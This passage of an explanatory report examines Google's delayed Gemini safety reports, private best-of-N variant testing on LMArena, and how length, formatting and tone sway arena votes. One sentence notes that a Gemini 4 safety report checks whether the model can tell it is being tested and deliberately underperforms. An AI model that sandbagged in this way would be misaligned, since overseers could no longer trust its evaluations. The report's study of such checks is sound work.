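Google's best defense is that the commitment sets no deadline, so Google did not literally break it by publishing a report after 22 days, or the dangerous-capability results after 34. But the stated purpose of the reports is to help people understand the systems they use, and anyone who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no report to read. The critics are right that a late report defeats much of that purpose. The May card also has no section on fairness and bias, a topic the White House text explicitly lists for these reports.

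The Seoul text is also vague about timing. It requires companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did, but the text does not define deployment, so Google could treat the production launch as deployment. The text requires outside testing only "as appropriate", and the governments it mentions for such testing are the companies' home governments. Google's home government is the United States, so the text did not oblige Google to give the model to the British institute.

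Google's record on paragraph VIII is weaker. A company could satisfy it with a few sentences saying who outside the company helped assess the model, or that nobody did. Google did not answer when journalists asked. Its 17-page card mentions "third party external testers" without naming them or giving their results.

### The lawmakers' letter

On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories based their complaint on paragraph VIII and called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They also rejected the experimental label, arguing that a company has deployed a model once any member of the public can use it.

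The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and say which outside testers evaluated each model and when. They were less fair about what Google had published by then, since their letter describes only a "minimal" model card and leaves out the 17-page version and the June report.

Google repeated that it was fulfilling its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's statement that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, so the public learned the testers' names from the magazine five months after the release. Google told TIME that the British institute had received the model only after March 25, so the institute's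 tests could not have informed the decision to release it.

Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish the safety report for its Deep Research tool. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it when the letter appeared. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London.

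### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google was much quicker with Gemini 3 Pro, whose model card was online on November 18, 2025, the day of the release. According to a note on a saved copy, Google posted the card hours before the launch and then took it down for a while. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promises more information than it gave in earlier cards. It published the dangerous-capability results separately that month, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

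Google's cloud documentation lists this model as a "public preview" with a discontinuation date in March 2026. Google's early 2025 policy would have let it wait for a production version before publishing a full report, but by this release it had stopped waiting.

Critics continued to complain that these documents contained too little. A reader of the newsletter thezvi objected that Google still did not name the outside testers of Gemini 3. After Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, the review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticized Google for giving only a short summary of the frontier safety tests. According to that summary, 3.1 Pro crossed several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed. Google provided less documentation for the update than for the first model in the family, which is close to what Bankston had feared in 2025.

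Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more than 30 pages long. It covers independent external testing and checks on whether the model can tell that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a Google post about the model's safety, is dated October 13, around the time ordinary users got access. Argon had been in the arena's ranking since September 30, so its score was again public about two weeks before the post.

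Google held back general access to Gemini 4 Carbon for longer than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to every free user within days and published the cybersecurity warning about a month later. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented cybersecurity as one of the new model's main strengths, and Google gave cyber defenders access first. Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait 13 days, until November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

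## Private testing before release

Google and other developers have collected arena votes on unreleased models under code names. Critics object that a company can enter several versions at once, see all the scores and release the version that did best, while the public never sees the other results. Few object to the practice of testing a model before release.

### How a private test works

LMSYS (2024) published rules for private tests in March 2024, five months before Google's first experimental release. The rules applied to models that the public could not download or use through an API or a website. The developer entered such a model in ordinary battles under a code name, and voters never learned its real name. The model stayed in battles until its rating had settled or the developer withdrew it. The arena then sent the developer the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and removed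 the model from the site.

The public ranking did not show models during private testing because it listed only models that anyone could use. If a developer later released a model, the arena published a score that included the votes from the private test. A developer that ran the model on its own servers also directly received every prompt that visitors sent to the model.

Suppose a company enters four candidates for its next release under separate code names, and a week or two later they have scores of 1,352, 1,340, 1,361 and 1,347. Using best-of-N selection, with N equal to four, the company releases the third candidate, and the ranking shows a new model with 1,361 points. A competitor that entered only one candidate sees this score but has no way of knowing about the other three candidates.

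### A study by competitors

The main evidence about private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Shivalika Singh and 12 colleagues published in April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses and had several in the arena. The others worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory.

The authors disclose this stake and explain how the study began. In the autumn of 2024 they entered a model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that it seemed to appear in fewer battles than commercial models. They asked the arena about this in November and learned during the discussion that some developers were privately testing several variants. They were clearly angry, and in their conclusion they call the conduct of the top laboratories "a new low for the AI research field". But they also listed every code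 name they found, with sample answers, and invited companies to correct them.

To find private variants, the researchers wrote a program that visited the arena from January to March 2025 and took part in about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. The program asked both models who they were, then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Since the arena discards such conversations, these votes should not have affected the ranking. When a code-named model consistently named the same company as its maker, the researchers attributed it to that company.

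By this count, Meta had 27 private variants in the text arena over the three months, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Several smaller developers had one each, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 in the arena for questions about images. The researchers could not identify the makers of 14 more models.

Asking a chatbot who made it is an unreliable test. Google's own 0801 answered "Bard", and most of the arena's own experimental models in these battles introduced themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers corrected for the ChatGPT answers only because they recognized the code names. Google's count is probably still sound, because the models behind eight of its ten code names each named Google as their maker in at least 47 conversations. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed many of the study's claims, but not the counts for Meta or Google. The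 true numbers may be higher, since the program captured only a small share of the battles.

### Google's ten code names

The code names were enigma, gemini-test, goblin, phantom, gremlin, specter, centaur, moonhowler, nebula and zizou-10. Responses from zizou-10 gave its name as Gemma, so it was presumably a version of Gemma 3. The other nine appear to have been Gemini models.

At least two of them were in the arena at the same time. On January 31, the program sampled 152 battles and found enigma in 52 and goblin in 36. Five days later, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental and the production version of 2.0 Flash. Either code name could have belonged to one of these models, but the study does not match code names to products.

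Without that match, it is hard to say how many variants Google had to choose from for any one release. Meta tested all 27 of its variants before a single launch, Llama 4, while Google released at least five Gemini models in the same three months. If Google spread its nine variants evenly, it had about two for each release, but it could also have entered seven versions of one flagship model and hardly tested the rest. Either way, Google's figure does not mean that each of its releases was the best of ten.

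The researchers suspect that Google was already doing this in November 2024, when Exp-1114 and Exp-1121 both reached first place within a week. They argue that models take a long time to develop, so a company is unlikely to take the lead twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. But laboratories don't build a new model from scratch for every release, so Google could have tested and released Exp-1114, then entered a later checkpoint of the same model. In that case it would have tested the candidates one at a time, without choosing between them. The code names from January are much better evidence of parallel testing.

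### How much picking the best adds

If a developer enters several copies of the same model, they all have the same true score, so any difference between their measured scores is luck. With 3,000 votes per copy, the standard error of each score is 347/√3000, or 6.3 points.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. For two copies of the same model, that gap has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.3, or about 9 points. The average size of a normally distributed gap is 0.8 times its standard deviation, or about 7.2 points here, and half of that is 3.6. A developer who tests the same model twice and keeps the better score therefore gains 3.6 points on average without improving the model.

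For N copies, the expected value of the highest score, measured in standard deviations above the mean, is

E(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The formula covers every value x the highest score could take. For x to be the highest, one of the N scores must equal x and the other N − 1 must fall below it. With ten copies, the result is 1.54 standard deviations, so luck alone adds about 10 points (1.54 × 6.3).

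In practice the variants differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, the measured scores vary because of both true differences and luck. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the measured scores is √(15² + 6.3²), or about 16.3 points. The best of ten now scores 1.54 × 16.3, or about 25 points, above the average variant.

Most of this gain is real. True differences account for 225 of the 265 units of variance, so on average 85% of the winner's lead, or about 21 points, reflects voters' real preference for the model. The other 4 points are luck, and new votes will gradually remove them.

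| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if they truly differ | Part that lasts | Part that fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 27 | 13 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 50 | 14 | 37 | 31 | 6 |

The gains are measured in arena points. Each variant receives 3,000 votes, and where the variants differ, their spread is 15 points. The first few variants provide most of the gain. Going from one variant to ten adds 25 points, and another 40 variants add only 12 more.

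A gain of 25 points would raise a model's win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to less than 54%, but in November 2026 little more than 25 points separated first place from tenth.

LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The study's appendix gives nearly 18, because it uses an approximation, √(2 ln N), that runs too high for so few variants. The exact formula gives 14, which lies between the two estimates, and they are only about 7 points apart.

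Luck on this scale cannot explain Google's largest gains. Even if all nine Gemini variants had been tested for 2.5 Pro Experimental alone, luck would have added about 9 points with identical variants and less with different ones. The model scored 57 points more than the 2.0 Pro checkpoint before it and 31 more than its nearest rival. Luck could easily produce leads of a few points, such as those that made headlines in November 2024.

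### The simulation

The study's best-known figure, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, is much larger than any of these. The researchers simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew to 50. They give the 100-point figure in a summary of their findings, but a few pages later, and again in the appendix, they write that 20 variants raise the best score by about 50 points.

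The two figures cannot describe the same simulation, because testing more variants never lowers the expected maximum. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points in measured scores. The best and worst of the ten would then be about 200 points apart. Google's best score rose by only 137 points between August 2024 and March 2025, so a 200-point gap between candidates for one release is hard to believe. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of 27 points, which is high but possible.

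LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily, so the result depended on their choice and not on anything in the arena. That is a fair criticism of the 100-point figure. Singh, Nan and colleagues left both figures out of their slides for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, later in 2025. By then the larger figure was already circulating. The Decoder had reported that ten entries could add around 100 points even when the versions were almost the same, but the gain for nearly identical versions is about a tenth of that.

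A second simulation supports a sounder conclusion, that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if its developer tests many variants and the other developer enters only one. This also happens with the numbers above. If one company's candidates average 20 points less than its rival's single entry, the best of ten candidates will still score about 5 points more than that entry on release. After many new votes, its lead will shrink to about one point.

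### Two tests in the real arena

In March 2025 the researchers tried the strategy themselves. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the arena that the models were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each plus or minus about 21 points. Four other models scored between the two.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins overlap and the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. Margins of that size imply about 1,000 votes per copy, and with so few votes, two copies of one model will differ by 12 points on average. However, a company that keeps only the higher score exploits this noise, so LMArena's reply confirms that testing several copies can raise a company's score. LMArena made a stronger point when it said that the two copies might still have received the same rank, since the ranking at that time took the margins into account.

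The second test used two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. This is closer to the choice a developer faces before a release. One version scored 1,097, with a margin of error of 25 to 29 points, and the other scored 1,059, with a margin of 18 to 23. Nine other models scored between them.

This gap of 38 points is more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points. The researchers describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of what the models obtained, which suggests that a typical gap was smaller. A single pair of models cannot establish how much variants usually differ, but a spread of 15 points looks reasonable given this result.

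### Charges of secrecy and favoritism

In its summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Cohere accuses LMArena of having "an unstated policy" that let selected companies test many models in parallel. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 1, 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the arena had capacity for. It said large laboratories enter more because they develop more models.

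The 2024 rules stated that developers could test unreleased models, withdraw them and receive the results in private. They did not mention that a developer could test several variants of one model at the same time, the part of the policy that matters most for best-of-N selection. LMArena implicitly acknowledged the omission when it promised, in the same reply, to state the permission explicitly. By mid-2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed every developer to test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints".

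LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, which is a good counterexample to the claim that access was unequal. Small developers such as Reka and StepFun also had private variants, so the arena did not restrict testing to a few large companies. But Cohere entered its private variants for the study, after its researchers had learned from the arena's staff that others were doing so. Its experience shows that the arena was willing to help developers who asked. A university laboratory that had only read the rules would not have known to ask for ten slots, and a laboratory with a single finished model would not have needed them.

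### Lucky scores and voters' taste

The more important disagreement is about any score gains that remain after the effect of luck fades. LMArena argues that selection bias quickly goes to zero because new visitors keep voting on the released model. By this argument, any larger gain must come from a better model, and a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

The first part of this argument holds, but how "quickly" the effect of luck shrinks depends on the number of new votes, because the arena pools votes from before and after the release. If a model has 3,000 votes from its private test, half of the boost from luck remains after 3,000 new votes, and a tenth remains after 27,000. In its reply, LMArena proposed marking scores as "provisional" until a model had 2,000 new votes. At that point, the model in this example would still have 60% of the boost.

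The researchers in effect answer the second part in an appendix to the revised paper, where they write that if variants truly differ, the gain from choosing the best one persists however many votes are collected. They call the whole gain bias, which is misleading because, after enough votes, the released model's score accurately describes how often voters prefer that model. Someone choosing a chatbot needs to know nothing else about its score. The score is too high only as a measure of the developer's typical candidate. This is unfair when people use the ranking to compare companies and one company has entered the best of ten variants while another has entered the only one it made.

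Whether the lasting gain is an improvement depends on why voters preferred the winning variant. The researchers note that by the end of development, a company usually has several candidates that perform similarly overall but do better on different tasks. A clear lead in the arena can decide which one it releases. The winner may be more accurate, or it may have a warmer tone or longer answers. If half of the variance in the variants' true scores came from accuracy and half from style, between 10 and 11 of the 21 lasting points in the earlier example would reflect style alone. New votes would never remove these points, because new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

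LMArena is comfortable with private testing, and in a post introducing the site calls it "a positive thing" when such testing helps developers suit their models to the preferences of millions of people. Its user guide is just as open about the process. According to Arena, companies have always tested many versions privately, and the code names let the public influence which ones move forward. This defense is reasonable if visitors' votes are a good guide to the quality of an answer. But if voters can be swayed by charm, each round of testing makes the released models slightly more charming, even when no one at the company intends it.

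Google has not said how much weight it gives to arena scores when it chooses between checkpoints. A company that also tests for accuracy, coding and safety may well reject the variant with the highest arena score. Its expected arena gain is then smaller than the table shows.

### What changed in the rules

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found the arena's first response to the study disappointing. The arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. This prevents a company from advertising one variant's score and releasing another, but a company can still compare all its variants' scores and release the winner. Willison asked for a footnote beside each top-ranked model showing how many variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

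Such a footnote would settle much of the argument. If ten variants of a Gemini model had all scored within a few points, readers would know that the whole family was strong. If one had scored 30 points above the rest, they could suspect luck or a style that pleased voters, and could estimate the effect of luck with the method above. The researchers went further and asked the arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three.

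The arena has tightened its rules since then, but it has adopted neither of these proposals.

| | March 2024 | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several variants at once | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fixed limit per developer | None | None | None |
| Scores of unreleased variants | Private | Private | Private |
| Scores that include votes from before release | No special label | "Provisional" if the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel | Always "preliminary" at first |
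| Minimum time a released model must stay available | Two weeks | Two weeks | 30 days |

The threshold in the 2025 plan would not have given any Google model a "provisional" label unless Google had many more private models than the ten the study found over three months. The current rule is better because it covers every model that received votes before its release, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes and gives no number.

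Google withdrew 0801, an early experimental model and its first to rank number one, after 26 days. Under the 30-day requirement in the rules Arena published in April 2026, Arena would have removed the model from the ranking.

In April 2025 Meta advertised the arena score of a Llama 4 model that it had customized to appeal to voters, but it released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" and promised to update its own policies. The Decoder reports that the public version did much worse when the arena later tested it. The 2025 conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but it still describes a provider that tested 27 variants before one took second place. Nothing in the study suggests that Google released a different model from the one it had tested.

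A developer that wants a score published before its model is generally available must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks, and must let visitors chat with it on the arena's site until then. Gemini 4 Argon entered the ranking about two weeks before its general release, which would fit this rule.

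Arena's rules still differ for released and unreleased models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. A developer can withdraw a private variant at any time, which keeps a bad result private.

Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the missing results from the arena's data. In 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking, but said that votes on models that never reached the ranking, if released, would be labelled "anonymous". Under its 2026 policy, LMArena promises to release only "portions" of the data. LMArena recorded new models in its changelog almost daily between April and October 2026, but no entry gives the number of private variants the developer had tested.

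## How length, formatting and tone affect votes

Voters may prefer an answer because it is more accurate, but also because it is longer, tidier or friendlier. In August 2024, the month Gemini first led the ranking, the arena's operators published a second version of the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, which they called style control. *Does style matter?*, the LMSYS post that introduced it, opens with two puzzles: why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested.

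### How style control works

The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit explains a vote only by which two models took part. Style control also uses four measurements of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Chatbots produce headings, lists and bold text with markdown, a set of simple symbols that a website displays as formatting. The formula for a battle between A and B becomes

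ln(odds that A wins) = (a − b)/173.7 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are the two models' scores, and 173.7 is 400/ln(10), which converts points into the natural logarithm of the odds. Without the four extra terms, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula in another form. Each z is how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's. Each γ is a style coefficient, the weight of that feature in the vote.

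To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum. A 520-token answer against a 500-token answer gets 20/1,020, or 0.02. A 40-token answer against a 20-token answer gets 20/60, or 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would only notice the difference in the second pair. LMSYS then rescales these numbers so that a z of 1 means one standard deviation across all battles. It treats headings, lists and bold text the same way.

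The fit estimates the scores and the style coefficients together. Suppose Gemini faces the same opponent in 1,000 battles. In 500 of them, the two answers are equally long, and Gemini wins half. In the other 500, Gemini's answer is twice as long, and Gemini wins 56%. The ordinary fit uses only the overall win rate of 53% and puts Gemini 21 points ahead. With style control, the fit gives both models the same score and attributes Gemini's extra wins to length.

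An adjusted score therefore estimates how a model would do if its answers always matched its opponents' in length and formatting, even if no such battles have taken place.

### What the coefficients mean in points

Length had by far the largest coefficient in LMSYS's August 2024 results. Multiplying each coefficient by 173.7 gives the arena points in the table.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features in the fit | Points per standard deviation | Coefficient, formatting only |
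|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | — |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

The conversion is correct only if the coefficients apply to standardized features and natural log-odds. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the arena's method in its own experiment, and its formula and its list of the arena's coefficients are consistent with both assumptions.

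An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore has an advantage equal to a 43-point lead, and should win about 56% of the time if the models are otherwise equal. Gemini-Exp-1114, one of Google's more celebrated improvements, led the previous Gemini by the same margin.

LMSYS does not give the size of a standard deviation in length difference. If it is about a third on the scale from −1 to 1, which is a guess, an answer must be twice as long as its rival to be one standard deviation longer. On the same assumption, a model whose answers are 10% longer than its rivals' would gain about 6 points.

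The formatting coefficients depend on what else is in the fit, as the last column of the table shows. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the fit without length attributed votes to lists that the full fit attributes to length. The length coefficient could be inflated in the same way if longer answers also tend to have something that LMSYS didn't measure, such as better explanations.

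### Gemini's ranks before and after adjustment

The two experimental 1.5 Pro models did not move in the rankings when LMSYS introduced style control, although some other Gemini models did. The 1.5 Pro models should have dropped sharply if they had reached the top mainly through long, heavily formatted answers.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length only | Adjusted for formatting only | Adjusted for both |
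|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro Exp 0827 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 Pro Exp 0801 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 Flash Exp 0827 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini Advanced, May 2024 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| 1.5 Pro preview, April 2024 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |

The May version of 1.5 Pro rose two places after the length adjustment and fell three after the formatting adjustment. It seems to have written fairly short answers with a lot of formatting, and the two effects canceled out. The April preview lost places with either adjustment.

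On the prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, 0827 rose from second to shared first, while 0801 slipped from second to third. Both changes were small, and the ranking rule let several models share a rank.

Several small, cheap models also fell. GPT-4o-mini went from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and the larger Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Google's cheap model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fell by fewer places than GPT-4o-mini. A plausible reason is that post-training can teach a small model to lay out an answer like a large one much more easily than it can give it the large one's knowledge.

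The critics' strongest example is Exp-1114, which fell from a shared first place to fourth after adjustment for style. The Decoder's headline said the model led "until you strip away the formatting", which is misleading because style control also adjusts for length, and in August length had mattered much more than all the formatting features combined. The article also describes the adjusted ranking as a measure of "pure content performance", although the ranking still reflects every aspect of style that the four features don't measure.

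With Exp-1121 a week later, Google rose from fifth to second in the adjusted ranking and from third to first in the ordinary one, according to an arena post reproduced by TestingCatalog. If Google had gained its 20 points that week mostly by making answers longer, its adjusted rank should have improved less than its ordinary rank, but it improved more. This is only crude evidence against the idea that Google was merely adding length, since a few points can be worth several places near the top.

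The evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automatic copy of the arena's table in a chat program's documentation, shows both kinds of rank on June 12, 2025. The copy lacks model names, but the scores identify the two leaders. *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains* reported that the June version had gained 24 points to reach 1,470, which puts the May version at 1,446. The top two rows, both Google's, have 1,478 and 1,446 points.

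| Developer of the model | Ordinary score | Ordinary rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2.5 Pro, June version) | 1,478 | 1 | 1 |
| Google (2.5 Pro, May version) | 1,446 | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 1,420 | 3 | 6 |
| xAI | 1,417 | 3 | 8 |
| Google | 1,396 | 8 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 1,373 | 11 | 5 |
| xAI | 1,361 | 12 | 44 |
| Google | 1,362 | 13 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 1,345 | 21 | 9 |

Both versions of 2.5 Pro kept their places after the adjustment for style, and they were still first and second with and without it in Cherry Studio's June 25 copy of the leaderboard. This is partly because a model with a 32-point lead can lose many points to the adjustment without being overtaken. The model would have led without any advantage from the four style features that LMArena measures, though style may still have contributed to its score. Google's lesser models did worse, and one fell eight places,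 but none fell nearly as far as the xAI model that went from 12th to 44th.

Style control has been the default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, so later headlines about Gemini's rank in the text arena generally refer to adjusted scores. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025, 2.5 Pro had 1,451 points and shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had 1,446. With the same default, Gemini 3 Pro took first place that November, and the three Gemini 4 models held the top places a year later. If MUFG copied the default table in April 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was tenth after adjustment, a strong result for a cheap model given how such models had fared in 2024.

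In August 2025, LMArena stopped adjusting its ranking of web-search answers for style, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there.

An adjusted score also depends on which votes the arena counts. From May 2025, a visitor could vote, ask a follow-up question and vote again on two newly chosen models, both of which received the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that including these later votes, about 30% of the total, lowered every Gemini model's adjusted score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

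Taking over a conversation from another company's model seems to explain a good part of Gemini's drop. 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash declined much less when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that Gemini makes a good first impression that wears off.

### Tone

Style control does not include tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues tested whether it should. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They told it to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation, so that a gentle answer about a death would not count as negative. They also counted emojis.

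Voters tended to prefer more positive answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, while positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. Very negative answers were an exception, beating neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that these answers came from requests such as "Roast me", where a polite answer would not be what the user wanted.

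A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 points, so enthusiasm would be worth more than twice as much as a standard deviation of length. But when the researchers added tone to the style-control formula, the coefficients for tone were small.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Very positive | 0.029 |
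| Positive | 0.015 |
| Neutral | −0.026 |
| Negative | −0.043 |
| Very negative | −0.003 |

If tone is on the same scale as length, a one-standard-deviation increase in "very positive" tone adds about 5 points. Changing an answer from neutral to very positive may span several standard deviations, so the full effect could be about 20 points, which is still far below 98.

The two results differ because the win rates compare answers from different models. If stronger models also tend to write more cheerful answers, those answers will win often even if voters do not care about cheerfulness. The regression controls for which models wrote the answers and how long they were. When Chen and colleagues left out length and formatting, the coefficient for "very positive" rose by about half, to 0.042, so enthusiastic answers must also have been longer or more formatted.

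The 64% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many votes a developer could gain by making a chatbot more cheerful. The regression supports a modest gain, enough to matter near the top of the ranking. When the regression included tone, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. The study doesn't single out any Gemini model.

Chen and colleagues planned to add sentiment control to every category of the ranking. But when Huang and colleagues followed the arena's style control in the autumn of 2026, they used only the original four features, so the default ranking probably still doesn't adjust for a cheerful tone.

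### Another ranking puts Gemini lower

Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers, started a competing ranking in September 2025. People chat with a model of their choice in Scale's own application, which occasionally offers them a blind comparison with another model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives ranks with and without adjustment, and 2.5 Pro did not keep its rank after the adjustment.

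| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length only | Adjusted for formatting only | Adjusted for waiting time only | Adjusted for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, May version | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Length caused nearly all of Gemini's fall. Gemini models wrote the longest answers in the ranking, and they lost the most points when Scale adjusted for length. Formatting did not lower their scores. In Scale's data, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time.

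Scale and the arena measure length differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Scale uses the difference in tokens, so it treats 2,500 tokens against 2,000 the same as 600 against 100. The arena's formula gives these pairs 0.11 and 0.71. A model that often writes very long answers to demanding questions, where its rivals also write long ones, will lose more under Scale's method. The arena's approach seems closer to how people read, since 500 extra tokens change a short answer much more than a long one.

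The voters differ too. Scale verifies its users and says 57% of them hold a professional or advanced degree. They mostly ask conversational questions, and coding makes up 12%. Neither group represents the general public. Scale's results still make it harder to claim that length did not help 2.5 Pro, because the model's lead survived the adjustment in the arena but not on Scale's ranking.

### How much style matters to other voters

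The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from it on 116 models, measuring only the text on the screen when the person voted.

When the researchers combined formatting, length and language in one regression, an answer that was one standard deviation longer had 8% better odds of winning. Bold text added 11%, and a varied vocabulary added 17%. These figures aren't comparable with the arena's, because the researchers standardized plain differences instead of proportional ones. But varied vocabulary, which isn't one of the arena's four features, had a stronger association with winning than length did. It might be another superficial attraction or a sign of a more precise answer.

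Bold text mattered much less to votes in conversations with several turns. People may pay less attention to formatting as they read more of a model's answers, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who stop after one answer.

Adjusting for all the factors together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places. Zilinskas and colleagues then compared both rankings with outside tests of ability and found no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side, which would be good for the arena too, since its default view now shows only one.

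Style coefficients can also differ between groups of models and voters. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues ran a small arena at a conference and online for assistants that AI agents had trained. In the first round, lists had a coefficient of 0.294, more than nine times LMArena's figure, and length had a coefficient of 0.169, with a margin of error that included zero. In the second round, with retrained models, the length coefficient was 0.394. These estimates used only about 800 votes in the first round and 1,100 in the second, so much of the change could be noise. LMArena found its coefficients fairly stable over time, which is expected given its far larger number of votes and more constant mix of models.

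*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses 241,768 battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, which the arena had released. Its model allows voters' tastes to vary with the question. Bold text, tables and lists helped a response most when people wanted information or practical advice. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but usually hurt in requests for practical guidance.

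Caoui also estimated how much more valuable chatbots became to the average user between July 2024 and July 2025. He attributed 61% of the gain to more capable models and the rest to tone, readability and formatting. For coding, the capability share was 71%. He measured capability using benchmark scores and a few other technical features, so if a model explains things better in a way that no benchmark measures, his results will count part of that improvement as style.

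### When two models are nearly equal

Style should matter most when the two models in a battle are otherwise alike. In a blog post, Liu (2026) tested this with a regression that used 11 simple text features from 98,000 released battles but not the content of the answers. Given one winning and one losing case, the regression ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 58.5% in battles between models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other.

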